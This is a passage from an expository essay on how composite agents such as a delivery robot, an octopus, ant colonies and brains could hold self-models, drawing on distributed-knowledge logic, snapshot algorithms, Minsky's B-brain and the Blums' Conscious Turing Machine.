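Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that the requirement doesn't apply to an agent whose goals extend only one step ahead, since it can be optimal without having learned anything about the probabilities. The robot's arm, which closes its fingers until a switch trips, may well be such an agent.

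Richens and colleagues' theorem is about an agent in a world. Applying it to a part whose world consists of the other parts is an inference, and the theorem fits that case only loosely. It requires the probabilities of the environment's responses to stay fixed, but parts that learn will change how they respond. It also concerns agents that can pursue many goals, while most parts pursue only a few. The probabilities describe how the environment responds, not its current state, which the theorem assumes the agent can already see.

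Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The extension is less useful for a part behind a thin interface than it first seems, because the goals in the proof still refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that an agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden world if the goals refer only to what it observes.

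The battery affects the navigation module only through the code and the power that reaches the wheels, so a very capable navigation module might predict both without a model of the battery's cells. One part's skill at working with another is therefore weak evidence that it has an accurate model of how the other works internally.

### The octopus

The octopus is a good test of these ideas because its arms do a great deal with little help from its brain. It has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a dog. According to *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (2022), three-fifths of them are in the arms and only 45–50 million are in the brain. About 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the optic lobes and the nervous system of the arms, or one fibre for about every 10,000 arm neurons.

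These fibres have a lot of information to carry, because each arm can bend almost without limit and has more than 200 suckers that feel, taste and smell. In *Do octopuses’ arms have a mind of their own?*, a release from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, the octopus researcher Tamar Gutnick calls this "a huge computational issue" for the brain.

The solution seems to be delegation. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus*, a 2022 review, describes a brain that selects a general programme of behaviour and broadcasts it, while circuits in the arms determine where and how to carry it out. Arms separated from the brain still reach, probe, grip with their suckers and recoil from unpleasant stimuli, with movements that resemble those of arms on a whole animal. The vertebrate spinal cord similarly runs reflexes and the rhythm of walking with little help from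 the brain.

It is less clear how much the octopus's brain knows about where its arms are. Levy and Hochner (2017), in *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion*, write that animals with skeletons use brain maps that preserve the layout of the body, such as the "little man" in the human brain. A soft arm with no joints is much harder to map. Older experiments by the zoologist Martin Wells suggested that the octopus lacks some information about arm position. *Classification and Evaluation of Octopus‐Inspired Suction Cups for Soft Continuum Robots*, a 2024 review, reports his finding that octopuses treated objects as identical by touch if they had the same ratio of flat surface to corner. The animals seemed to register local bending in the suckers, but not how the whole arm lay around the object. This evidence is indirect, because the brain might receive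 information about an arm's position without using it to judge shape.

Even the small number of fibres could carry a coarse picture of the arms. If each fibre could only fire or stay silent at a given moment, 30,000 of them could still carry up to 30,000 bits. Recording the positions of 20 points on each of eight arms, with three coordinates per point and ten bits per coordinate, would take 4,800 bits. The fibres also have other functions, including carrying commands outwards, but their capacity is small only in comparison with the activity in the arms.

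Recent work has made octopus arms look more independent of the brain in some ways. A 2022 study by Kuuspalu and colleagues, summarised in Neuroscience News' *Unique Features of Octopus Create an Entirely New Way*, found nerve cords that run from one arm past the next two arms to the third. Arms can coordinate without the major brain regions, and these cords offer a route for doing so. Even a brain that received every signal sent to it could therefore miss some of what the arms exchange.

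*In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement* (2025) also recorded nerve signals in a detached arm, and found that the number of impulses in the first tenth of a second after stimulation helped predict how the arm would move. The arm therefore contained information about its coming movement even with no brain attached. In *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* (2025), animals searching for an item hidden under a dome often used three to five arms at once. Their sweeping movements looked stereotyped enough that they might need little or no central control, though that is an interpretation of the behaviour.

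An octopus's brain may not keep track of all eight arms at once, but it can apparently get enough information from one arm when a task depends on it. In an experiment that Gutnick and colleagues published in 2020, octopuses reached a single arm into a forked maze they couldn't see into, with food on one side. Most of them learned which way to send the arm. This is hard to explain unless the brain received some information about the arm's movement or what it touched, and could learn from it.

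## Knowledge that the parts hold only together

The octopus in the maze could use what its arm had felt because the information reached its brain. But a composite agent can contain all the facts needed for a conclusion without any part being able to draw it. Suppose the delivery robot is about to return to its charging bay. The battery module knows that the charge is below 10%, and the navigation module knows that the trip home needs more than 10%. Together these facts imply the robot can't get home. But the battery module has sent the navigation module only the code "low", which it also sends when a nearly full battery is cold, so the navigation module starts the trip.

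### From distributed to common knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a precise sense in which the robot "knows" that it can't get home. On their definition, a part knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation that could arise in the system and would give the part the same information. The part doesn't have to be aware of the fact or calculate anything. For a group of parts and a fact φ, they define several levels:

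- Dφ, distributed knowledge: someone who knew everything that each part knows would know φ.
- Sφ: some part knows φ.
- Eφ: every part knows φ.
- E²φ: every part knows Eφ. Likewise, E³φ means that every part knows E²φ, and so on.
- Cφ, common knowledge: Eφ, E²φ, E³φ and so on without end are all true.

Each level implies the next:

Cφ ⇒ … ⇒ E²φ ⇒ Eφ ⇒ Sφ ⇒ Dφ ⇒ φ

If φ is "the robot can't get home", only Dφ holds. There are four possible situations, because the charge may or may not be below 10% and the trip may or may not need more than 10%. The battery module can rule out the two with a higher charge, and navigation can rule out the two with a shorter trip. That leaves only the one in which the robot is stranded.

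If the battery module sends navigation the exact charge, navigation can work out that the robot is stranded, so Sφ holds. If navigation then sends this conclusion to the other two modules and the messages arrive, Eφ holds. E²φ does not hold yet, because navigation doesn't know that they arrived.

The higher levels can affect what the parts can learn, even about themselves. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes when their father asks again. Without the announcement they could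 never have worked it out, because Alice would have thought Bob might not know there was any mud.

If the parts' knowledge comes entirely from a shared memory, whatever one part knows is common knowledge, so all these levels are the same. The levels differ in the robot because each module has its own memory and learns about the others through messages.

*Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (Ågotnes and Wáng, 2016) shows that parts can have distributed knowledge of a statement that they would not know after pooling their information. For example, the battery and navigation modules can have distributed knowledge that the charge is below 10% and navigation does not know it. The battery module's state establishes the first half, and navigation's state establishes the second. But if they pool their information, navigation learns the charge and the statement becomes false. An engineer who read both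 memories without altering them could know the statement while it was true, but navigation never could. A complete self-model would have to include what each part doesn't know, and pooling the parts' information to build one changes what they know.

*Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) describes distributed knowledge as backward-looking, because the parts can pool their information to discover what was true before they pooled it. The paper compares 12 definitions, which differ in how the parts share information and in whether one part or all of them must learn the result. Under the most common definition, a system has distributed knowledge that a situation doesn't hold if the state of one part, such as a battery module, rules it out, even if that part has no code that can express this to the others.

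### Coordinated attack and the shared self-model

The computer scientist Jim Gray posed the coordinated attack problem in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills above an enemy-held valley. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and any messenger may get lost. General A sends "Attack at dawn", and the message arrives. A doesn't know that it has arrived, so General B sends an acknowledgement. The acknowledgement arrives too, but B doesn't know that it has, and B knows that A won't attack without it.

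No number of acknowledgements is enough to guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan did guarantee one, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it could work. That number can't be zero, because neither general attacks if no messages arrive. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. Since the plan guarantees that nobody attacks alone, the other general must also attack either way. The plan would therefore work with one fewer message, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

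Halpern and Moses explain this in terms of knowledge. If a plan guarantees that the generals never attack separately, then whenever they attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge, and common knowledge requires every level. If any message may fail to arrive, sending messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so anyway. Some facts can still become common knowledge in other ways. If the parts share a clock, for example, at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

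Even if every message is guaranteed to arrive, uncertain timing can prevent the parts from reaching common knowledge. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly one millisecond, and the sender doesn't include the time of sending. Each further level of "A knows that B knows" then takes another millisecond. After a second the parts have reached a thousand levels, but they will never reach common knowledge. If they share a clock and the message includes the time of sending, its content becomes common knowledge within a millisecond.

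Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, point out that the parts can't attain common knowledge because a fact must become common knowledge for all of them at the same instant, and practical systems can't guarantee perfect simultaneity. The infinite number of levels is not the real obstacle. In a system with finitely many states, some finite level is equivalent to common knowledge, and the parts can't reach that level either.

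A shared self-model does not need common knowledge. If all three of the robot's modules have a copy of navigation's table, each knows what is in it, which is only level E. If the table also included the entry "every module now has this table", and this entry was never wrong, every module would know the contents, know that every module knew them, and so on, which is common knowledge. Over unreliable connections, the modules can share a model of the robot, but they can't have common knowledge that they share it. This lack of common knowledge does no harm while each module acts on its own copy, but it matters when two modules must act at the same moment or not at all.

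Weaker forms of common knowledge are often enough. Halpern and Moses define a time-bounded form, in which all the parts learn a fact within a fixed interval of one another and know that this is so. The parts can reach it if every message is guaranteed to arrive within a known time. An even weaker form requires only that every message arrive eventually. The generals can't reach either form, because their messengers may never arrive. Fagin and colleagues add that if small delays, such as ten milliseconds, make no difference to a task, it may be accurate enough to treat the parts as hearing an announcement simultaneously, and so as having common knowledge of it.

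When messages can get lost, the remaining option is to accept some risk of disagreement. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, analyse an algorithm by the computer scientists George Varghese and Nancy Lynch. Applied to the robot, it lets the modules decide whether to go ahead with a joint action after R rounds of messages:

1. Before the first round, one module picks a whole number from 1 to R at random, called the key, and includes it in its messages.
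2. Each module keeps track of its level, which starts at 0. It reaches level 1 when it has heard, directly or through others, whether every other module is ready. It reaches level 2 when it has heard that every other module has reached level 1, and so on.
3. After the last round, a module goes ahead if it knows that all the modules are ready and its level is at least as high as the key. Otherwise it holds back.

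Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that the levels measure nested knowledge. A module at level 3, for example, knows E²φ but not E³φ, where φ is the statement of which modules are ready. Because the modules' final levels differ by at most one, they disagree only if the key equals the higher level. With R rounds, the chance of this is at most 1 in R, so 100 rounds reduce it to at most 1%.

They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, which improves on an earlier lower bound of 1/(R + 1). They arrange possible runs in a chain, from one in which no messages arrive to one in which they all do. For each pair of neighboring runs, some module can't tell the two apart, so its chance of going ahead must be the same in both. A module's chance of going ahead has to rise from 0 to 1 in R steps along the chain, and no step can be larger than the permitted risk of disagreement. The 1-in-R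 guarantee assumes that whatever destroys the messages can't read the key, since an enemy who knew the key could cut communication at the worst moment.

### Taking a snapshot of a changing system

Finding out the robot's overall state is easier than agreeing on a joint action, because only one part has to learn the result. But the parts keep changing while that part is finding out. Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, compare the problem to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. Covering the sky takes several photographers, who can't all take their pictures at the same instant or make the birds keep still.

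A log that records the robot's modules and the connections between them at different times can show an impossible state. Suppose the modules pass around a single permit to draw heavy current. The log records that navigation has the permit. Navigation then sends it to the arm, and the log records the connection between them while the permit is in transit. The log now shows two permits. If the log instead records the connection before navigation sends the permit, and records navigation afterwards, it shows no permits.

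Chandy and Lamport's algorithm avoids this with a special message called a marker, which separates what a part sent before recording its state from what it sent later:

1. Any module can start. It records its own state and then sends a marker along each of its outgoing connections before sending anything else.
2. When another module receives its first marker, it records its own state and records the connection that brought the marker as empty. It then sends a marker along each of its own outgoing connections before sending anything else.
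3. When a module that has already recorded its state receives a marker on a further connection, it records which messages arrived on that connection after it recorded its state and before the marker. These count as messages in transit.
4. When every module has received a marker on every incoming connection, the modules send their records to the part that needs the full picture.

With this algorithm, navigation records that it has the permit, sends the marker, and only then sends the permit. The arm receives the marker before the permit, so it records that it has no permit and that the connection is empty. The snapshot shows one permit.

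The snapshot may still show a state that never existed. Suppose navigation records itself as parked, sends its marker and starts driving. Then, before the marker reaches the arm, the arm finishes gripping a parcel, sends the message "parcel secured" and changes its state from "gripping" to "holding". When the marker arrives, the arm records itself as holding. The snapshot shows a parked robot holding a parcel, with "parcel secured" on its way to navigation, but the robot was already driving when the arm finished gripping.

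Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could nevertheless have passed through the recorded state on its way from its actual state when recording began to its actual state when recording ended. In the example, starting to drive and finishing the grip had no effect on each other, so they could have happened in the opposite order. The robot would then have passed through the recorded state and ended up in the same final state.

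Snapshots are therefore reliable for stable properties such as deadlock, which remain true once they become true. Suppose the arm is waiting for the battery module to grant it current, the battery module is waiting for navigation to stop the wheels, and navigation is waiting for the arm to confirm its grip. Each module knows only what it is itself waiting for. If a snapshot shows a deadlock, the robot is deadlocked when the recording ends. If it shows none, there was no deadlock when the recording began, though one may have developed since. Halpern and Moses describe detecting a deadlock as turning distributed knowledge into knowledge that at least one part has.

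A self-model assembled from reports taken at different times is thus better evidence of lasting conditions than of momentary ones. A nurse who relied on the snapshot of the parked robot to tell whether it had secured the parcel before it moved would get the wrong answer. Two parts may also take different snapshots. *Complete CALM* (2026) notes that two consistent snapshots can each include events that the other lacks, so neither is simply more recent.

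Chandy and Lamport's guarantee also requires that messages arrive in the order the parts sent them and that no part fails. *Why Atomicity Matters to AI/ML Infrastructure* (2026) points out that the clusters of chips used to train AI systems meet neither condition. Each part must also record its own state in one uninterrupted step. In a database, according to *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025), this means a copy of the data can't complete any transactions while it records its state.

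Even an accurate report may be out of date by the time a part acts on it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes this problem in groups of language-model agents that share a memory. One agent reads an empty entry, another fills it in, and the first then acts as if it were still empty. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes a safeguard in which each agent lists everything its decision depended on and, before the decision takes effect, the system checks that none of it has changed. This list is difficult for a language model to provide because a price it read five turns ago may still influence the order it places now.

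### Self-awareness without a centre

A snapshot is useful only if some part collects the records. No ant collects such records for its colony, yet the ants adjust their work to what the colony is doing. Mitchell argues that the colony's overall state is encoded in statistics that each ant samples locally, through the other ants it meets. In her view, the ants interpret this representation collectively, as each acts on its own sample.

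A rough calculation shows how an ant colony could respond more accurately than any ant in it. Suppose 30% of the ants are doing nest maintenance, and each of 1,000 idle ants meets ten others and takes up maintenance with a probability equal to the share of maintenance workers among those ten. A single ant's sample will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. But about 300 of the idle ants will take up maintenance, give or take 14, so the colony's response will typically be off by only 1.4 percentage points, even though no ant has this more accurate figure. The calculation assumes that the samples are independent, and they would be less so if neighbouring ants kept meeting the same workers.

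Mitchell's other main example is the immune system. Trillions of white blood cells called lymphocytes circulate in the body, each with receptors that fit a certain range of molecular shapes. If a lymphocyte binds strongly enough to a pathogen and gets go-ahead signals from others that have done the same, it multiplies, and its daughter cells mutate. The daughters that bind best have the most offspring, so the population of lymphocytes gradually comes to match the pathogens in the body. Foraging ants do something similar. An ant that finds food leaves a chemical trail on its way back to the nest, other ants are more likely to follow stronger trails, and trails that no ant renews fade.

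These are mainly models of the outside world, though. The lymphocytes represent pathogens and the trails represent food. To have a self-model, the immune system would need information about its own effects. The mathematician Lee Segel proposed that it gets this from three kinds of molecular signal, which indicate harm from pathogens, successful kills, and harm the immune system does to the body. The last kind would weaken the immune response nearby. Mitchell calls the proposal speculative, although inflamed tissue does produce molecules with this effect. The way ants divide their work is better evidence of a distributed self-model.

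According to Seeley, biological systems lack a centre when their many parts can't communicate or compute well enough to support one. Biological systems with powerful communication networks usually have parts with stable physical connections, like the cells of an animal's body. Worker insects move around the nest, which Seeley thinks has prevented colonies from evolving such a network. A centre also takes a lot of resources to maintain, and losing it can disable the whole system.

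The parts of a system without a centre can be sophisticated. A honeybee scout spends 20 to 40 minutes inspecting a tree cavity as a possible nest, assessing its volume, entrance size and height above the ground. She then adjusts the length and pace of her dance to the quality of the site. Seeley argues that an intelligent part may still be poorly informed. By the same reasoning, making the robot's modules more intelligent would not give it a central self-model if they still exchanged as little information as they do now.

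The lack of a centre can also be harmful. When an ant colony moves to a new nest, some workers carry the brood out of the old nest while others carry it back in. Seeley also cites a report of army ants in Guyana that followed one another in a circle some 100 metres across for two days, gradually dying of exhaustion.

### When distributed knowledge is a self-model

The army ants had distributed knowledge that they were going in a circle. Anyone who pooled the information about where each ant was and which ant it was following could have seen that the column had no front. Nothing in the colony combined this information, so the knowledge did not affect what the ants did.

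Breuer's theorem limits what one part of the robot can know, but the states of all the parts together are the state of the whole, so the robot always has complete distributed knowledge of its current state. A heap of gravel does too, if each stone's position counts as information the stone has. Distributed knowledge therefore can't be enough for a self-model, just as being in a state isn't enough to represent it.

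A better test is whether something in the system can use the combined information to predict, report or act. The robot that sets off for its charging bay without enough charge fails this test. It would pass if navigation could request the exact charge when planning a trip, even when it hadn't done so. Likewise, a robot can use its distributed knowledge of a deadlock if it already has a working snapshot routine, but not if its engineers would first have to add one.

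*Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which distributed knowledge is what a group's members actually come to know by communicating. This excludes the gravel example, but it also excludes cases in which the parts use a fact together without any of them learning it, as when each of the robot's modules cuts its power by a neighbour's shortage and the cuts add up to the right total.

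Parts can jointly use a fact that none of them knows. For example, the number of ants that take up maintenance depends on how many are already doing it, although no ant's state determines that number. One objection to the use test is that whatever uses a fact must know it, so the model isn't distributed after all. This is true if a single part uses the fact. If a relay cuts the motor when, and only when, the charge is too low for the trip, the relay knows on Halpern and Moses's definition that the charge is too low.

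The test distinguishes an ant colony from Simon's building, although the building could be said to use information about its own temperature, since heat flows between neighbouring cubicles until the temperature is even. An ant that happens to meet unusually many maintenance workers may be misled into work that doesn't need doing. Heat flow can't go wrong in this way, because the flow between two cubicles depends only on those two and doesn't stand in for the state of the rest of the building. The boundary is not sharp, and very simple regulators will be hard to classify.

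Whether a system passes also depends on what it uses the knowledge for. An ant colony can use the distribution of its workers to reassign them, but it can't describe that distribution or plan next week's work from it. Either would require some part of the colony to gather the information in one place.

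## Self-knowledge through a shared workspace or a monitoring part

Most theories that divide the human mind into parts include a place that gathers information from those parts, something an ant colony lacks. In some theories, it is a monitoring part that watches other parts. In others, it is a workspace, a small store whose contents reach every part. Several theories use both.

### Minsky's B-brain

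The AI researcher Marvin Minsky described a monitoring part in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He uses "agent" for any part of the mind simple enough to understand by itself, so many of his agents are only modules, with nothing like beliefs. Groups of agents form "agencies", and he writes in the book's glossary that these usually exploit one another, meaning that one uses another's activity without understanding how it works. Closer To Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind* quotes his later suggestion that the insulation between parts of the brain may matter even more than the connections, because too many connections would cause a traffic jam.

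Minsky calls introspection a myth, if it means perceiving the mind's operations directly. Agencies can record little of what has just happened, and messages between them take time, so in his view consciousness can represent only a little of the recent past and never the present. He also holds that each attempt to inspect a short-term memory distorts it.

A mind can still watch itself in a limited way. In *B-Brains*, a section of the same book, Minsky divides a brain into two parts. The A-brain's inputs and outputs connect to the outside world, while the B-brain's connect only to the A-brain. B can learn to recognize patterns in A's activity and respond to them. For example, B can make A do something else if A seems to be repeating itself, or take a higher-level view if A is occupied with too much detail.

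B doesn't need to represent what A's activity is about. Minsky compares B to a management consultant, who can assess a client's strategy without understanding all the details of the client's business. In the delivery robot, a B-module could detect that navigation had sent the same command 20 times in a row and interrupt navigation, without representing wheels or corridors. But this lack of detail also leads to mistakes. When a person adds up a long column of numbers, B may mistake the work for a loop and interfere, and the person then finds it hard to concentrate and complains of being bored.

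Minsky considers such a system partly self-aware, to the extent that B knows what is happening in A. This self-knowledge is limited. The robot's B-module could have reported to the nurse that navigation was stuck, but not that a parcel had slipped.

The B-brain avoids an old objection to inner observers, named after the homunculus, or "little man". If a person can see and decide only because a little man in the head sees and decides, then the little man needs another one in his own head, and so on without end. The objection is sound against an observer that has all the abilities it is supposed to explain, but the B-brain needs only a short memory and a way to compare recent entries to detect repetition. A few lines of code can do that with no observer inside them. Minsky mentions that a C-brain could watch the B-brain, but the B-brain works without one.

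The regress therefore stops, but nothing monitors the last monitor. Letting A and B watch each other would fix this, but Minsky warns that the whole system might become unstable if they watch each other too closely. For example, if A restarts its task whenever B interrupts it, B may count each restart as another repetition and interrupt again, so that A never finishes.

### A self made of several models

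In *The Self* (2005), a draft chapter of a later book, Minsky argues that people have many models of themselves and switch among them. He compares this to diagnosing a car that won't start. A stuck key calls for a model of mechanical parts, a missing spark for a model of electrical circuits, and an empty tank for a model of fuel and combustion. Similarly, a woman he calls Joan thinks of herself as sociable among friends and as anxious and reclusive among strangers.

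Joan could try to combine these models into one. Minsky thinks this would fail because changing a model to fit one setting can cause errors in settings where it used to work, and because a model that covered everything would be too complex to use. Even a person who could observe their own entire mind at once would have to simplify what they saw. In an afterword to a novel, Minsky (1984) similarly says that computer icons are meant to represent how a person can use a program, not how the program works.

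No part can hold a complete model of the whole, according to the counting argument. Minsky argues that a complete model would be of little use even if a part could hold it. His argument is plausible for everyday decisions, but it doesn't show that parts must be unable to use one another's models. In his example, a city's power, parks and streets departments all have maps and charts of the town, but other departments can use few of them. He allows that the city might seem to have more of a personality if someone assembled the maps and charts efficiently.

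Minsky's theories are better read as demonstrations of what is possible than as findings about the brain. He admits in the glossary that nobody had simulated them, partly because he hadn't specified them clearly enough.

### What a broadcast makes knowable

In global workspace theory, the cognitive neuroscientist Bernard Baars compares the mind to a theatre. Many specialized processes work unconsciously and in parallel, and they compete to put something on a small stage. Whatever is on the stage reaches the whole audience, and the theory identifies it with the contents of consciousness.

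The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum have made the theory mathematically precise. They call their model the Conscious Turing Machine. Blum and Blum (2021), in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, presented an early version, and Blum and Blum (2024), in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, describe a more developed one. It works as follows:

1. At each tick of a central clock, each of 2²⁴ processors (about 17 million) submits a "chunk". This contains the processor's address, the time, a short message called a gist, and a positive or negative number that shows how important the message is and whether it is good or bad news.
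2. The chunks compete in pairs, as in a tennis tournament, and the winner of each pair moves up to the next round. After 24 rounds one chunk is left.
3. One tick later, every processor receives the winning chunk and stores it.

Chance plays a part in each match. The Blums prove that in one version of the competition, a chunk's probability of winning is proportional to a measure of its importance, wherever it starts in the tournament. Suppose the delivery robot had such a workspace and a fourth module for a camera. The arm submits the chunk "the parcel slipped" with importance 4, the battery module submits "the cells are cold" with importance 2, and navigation and the camera each submit a chunk with importance 1. The arm's chunk beats the battery module's with probability 4/6. If the winner of each match carries the combined importance of both chunks into the final, the arm's chunk then competes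 with importance 6 against 2 and wins with probability 6/8. Its overall chance is 4/6 × 6/8 = 1/2, which is its share of the total importance.

The broadcast gives every part the winning content, and in the Blums' machine all the processors receive it at the same tick. If the design guarantees this, it is common knowledge in Halpern and Moses's sense that this content has won, though the content may still be false. The parts of a brain are unlikely to receive a broadcast at exactly the same time, so they could have at most a weaker form of common knowledge.

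A workspace also lets one part question all the others. The Blums give the example of a guest at a party who can't remember a woman's name. The question wins the competition, and the broadcast sets many processors searching. One recalls that the two met in a neuroscience class. Another wrongly suggests that her name begins with S. An hour later, as the guest drives home, a processor submits "Tina" with great certainty, and the name reaches the stage. In the same way, a part of the robot could have asked over the loudspeaker why the wheels had stalled and collected the missing facts over several rounds.

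### What stays hidden

The guest remembers the name but doesn't know how or where the search found it. The workspace contains results but leaves out the losing chunks and most of the processing that produced the results. The winning chunk in the Blums' machine does carry two totals, from which processors can work out how important, and how good or bad, the submitted messages were on average. If the arm's message won, the robot's other modules could work out that the average importance was 2, but not that the cells were cold.

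The broadcasts are also very small compared with the machine. A gist contains at most eight "words", each of which points to an earlier broadcast. In the Blums' example the machine runs for 2³⁴ ticks, so there are at most 2³⁴ broadcasts and a gist can carry at most about 8 × 34 = 272 bits. Sending a single bit about each processor would take more than 61,000 ticks. At eight ticks per second this is over two hours, so the first bits would be badly out of date by the end.

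Practice further limits what the machine can report about itself. When two processors win the competition one after the other, a direct link forms between them, and they can later communicate without using the workspace. The Blums compare this to learning to ride a bicycle, which takes conscious attention at first and very little later. Processors store what they submit to the competition and what they receive by broadcast, but not what travels over links. The Blums point out that the machine therefore can't fully explain why it did something. If the robot's arm and battery module formed a link after a few slipped parcels, the robot would handle surges better but be less able to explain them.

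*Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* argues that the small workspace is not well suited to holding the larger amounts of information that a complex problem might require. The Blums would presumably answer that the processors hold this information, since each has a full record of past broadcasts. This takes a great deal of memory, and the Blums do not offer their machine as a model of the brain.

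### Testing the workspace in the brain

In the neural version of workspace theory, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to the broadcast. The theory predicts that activity there "ignites", or suddenly increases, when the contents of the workspace change. According to its rival, integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself and is located mainly towards the back of the brain.

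*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that tested the two theories against each other. Supporters of both theories helped to design it and agreed in advance what would count as failure, and neutral teams carried it out. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and showed its subject from the front, the left or the right. Participants watched for two rare targets, so only some categories mattered to the task. The teams used magnetic resonance imaging on 120 people, magnetic sensors around the head on 102, and electrodes inside the skull on 34 patients with epilepsy.

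| Question | Workspace theory's prediction | Integrated information theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas carry information about what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex does | The back of the brain does, and prefrontal signals add nothing | Both carried the category. Only the back clearly carried the orientation. Prefrontal signals added nothing |
| What happens while a picture is on the screen? | Short prefrontal bursts when it appears and disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it is there | A prefrontal burst when it appeared, but none when it disappeared. Some lasting activity at the back, but not for orientation |
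| Which areas synchronize? | Prefrontal and visual category areas, briefly | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is there | No lasting synchrony at the back. The planned measure supported neither theory, but another found brief prefrontal connections |

The hardest result for workspace theory to explain is the missing second burst of activity. The picture's disappearance changed what people saw, so the workspace should have updated. But none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted bursts at both the picture's appearance and its disappearance. Weak recordings probably don't explain this, because many of the same electrodes responded strongly when the picture appeared. Integrated information theory better predicted how long activity lasted, but the lack of lasting synchrony contradicts its claim that a network's connectivity determines what is conscious.

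Ferrante and colleagues declined to name either theory the winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) concludes that neither theory's central prediction fully held up, and notes that supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues have since proposed a further test in monkeys and mice, in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026).

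The experiment tested where in the brain the workspace might be, not whether minds broadcast at all. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could change the proposed location and keep the computational idea. The participants were also looking at pictures, not reporting on their own minds. The experiment still bears on self-knowledge because it found that the prefrontal cortex carried a picture's category but no detectable information about which face or object it showed. Ferrante and colleagues ask whether the prefrontal cortex might broadcast only some contents, such as abstract categories. If so, a self-model built from broadcasts would be coarser than the experience it describes.

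### Knowing that one had a thought

A part can receive a broadcast without anything in the system recording that the broadcast happened. In *Subagents, introspective awareness, and blending*, Sotala illustrates this with a robot whose workspace holds five contents in succession:

1. It's raining outside.
2. Battery low.
3. Technological unemployment protestors are outside.
4. Battery low.
5. I'm now recharging my battery.

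At the first step, the whole system has the information that it is raining. None of the later steps gives it the information that it was aware of the rain. The first content is lost unless a subagent has saved it. But if one subagent keeps track of what passes through the workspace, it can submit a sixth content, that at time 1 there was the thought that it's raining outside.

Sotala calls such summaries moments of introspective awareness, a term from the meditation book *The Mind Illuminated*. They let the rest of the system act on facts about its own thinking. On walks, Sotala began to check what had been in his mind a few seconds earlier, and he was surprised by how many thoughts he would normally have forgotten. He was frustrated by how many were useless rumination, and he thinks noticing this helped him ruminate less.

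The psychologist Susan Blackmore draws a different conclusion from similar observations. She had her students ask themselves many times a day, "Am I conscious now?" They usually felt that they were, but grew less sure that they had been conscious a moment earlier. Blackmore argues that there is no stream of consciousness, and that people make up a story about one whenever they ask whether they are conscious. Sotala agrees that people construct the answer on the spot, but argues that someone can be aware of something without being aware of that awareness. A first attempt at the question may fail because the summarizing subagent lacks a clear target for its memory search.

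His reply shows that the students' reports are compatible with a stream, but they don't favour either view. Blackmore found that with practice the students could extend the feeling of being conscious to a minute or two. Sotala's subagent may have become better at finding records of past states through this practice, or it may only be producing more confident stories. Telling these apart would require evidence of the earlier states that did not come from the subagent.

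### Blending and unblending

The same mechanism can mark where a belief came from. If the robot's workspace contains "It's raining outside", every subagent treats the rain as a fact, and none can question it based on how reliable its source is, because no source is attached. If the workspace instead contains "Sensor 62 is reporting that it's raining outside", a subagent with information about sensors can add that sensor 62 is reliable 38% of the time, and another can conclude that there is a 38% chance of rain. That conclusion follows only if 38% of the sensor's rain reports are true.

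Sotala uses this to explain what some therapists call blending, in which a person experiences a subagent's output as simply true. Someone angry with a friend may think "my friend is a horrible person" and take it for a fact. In partial blending, only some of these thoughts arrive marked as thoughts. The person realizes that the anger may be unfair but still speaks in a hostile tone. In unblending, nearly all of them arrive in a form such as "this subagent is thinking that my friend is horrible", and the other subagents no longer treat the claim as established.

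The Blums' machine attaches this information automatically, because every chunk includes its sender's address and the time. Its messages normally have the form "Sensor 62 is reporting rain", and blending would mean that the receivers ignored the address. However, an address is useful only to a part that knows something about the sender. Navigation would gain little from knowing that a message came from the battery module unless it also knew that this module sends "low" when its cells are cold.

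### How a machine could learn which parts are its own

The Blums' machine also has to learn what it consists of. Its processors jointly build a Model-of-the-World, a collection of labelled sketches of things inside and outside the machine. At first the model contains one blob that stands for both the machine and everything else. To find out whether a leg belongs to it, the machine moves the leg in the model, which sends a command to the real leg, and then checks through its sensors whether the real leg moved. After enough successes, it labels the sketch SELF. An infant machine may give its mother the same label, because she comes whenever it cries, and remove the label once she fails to come.

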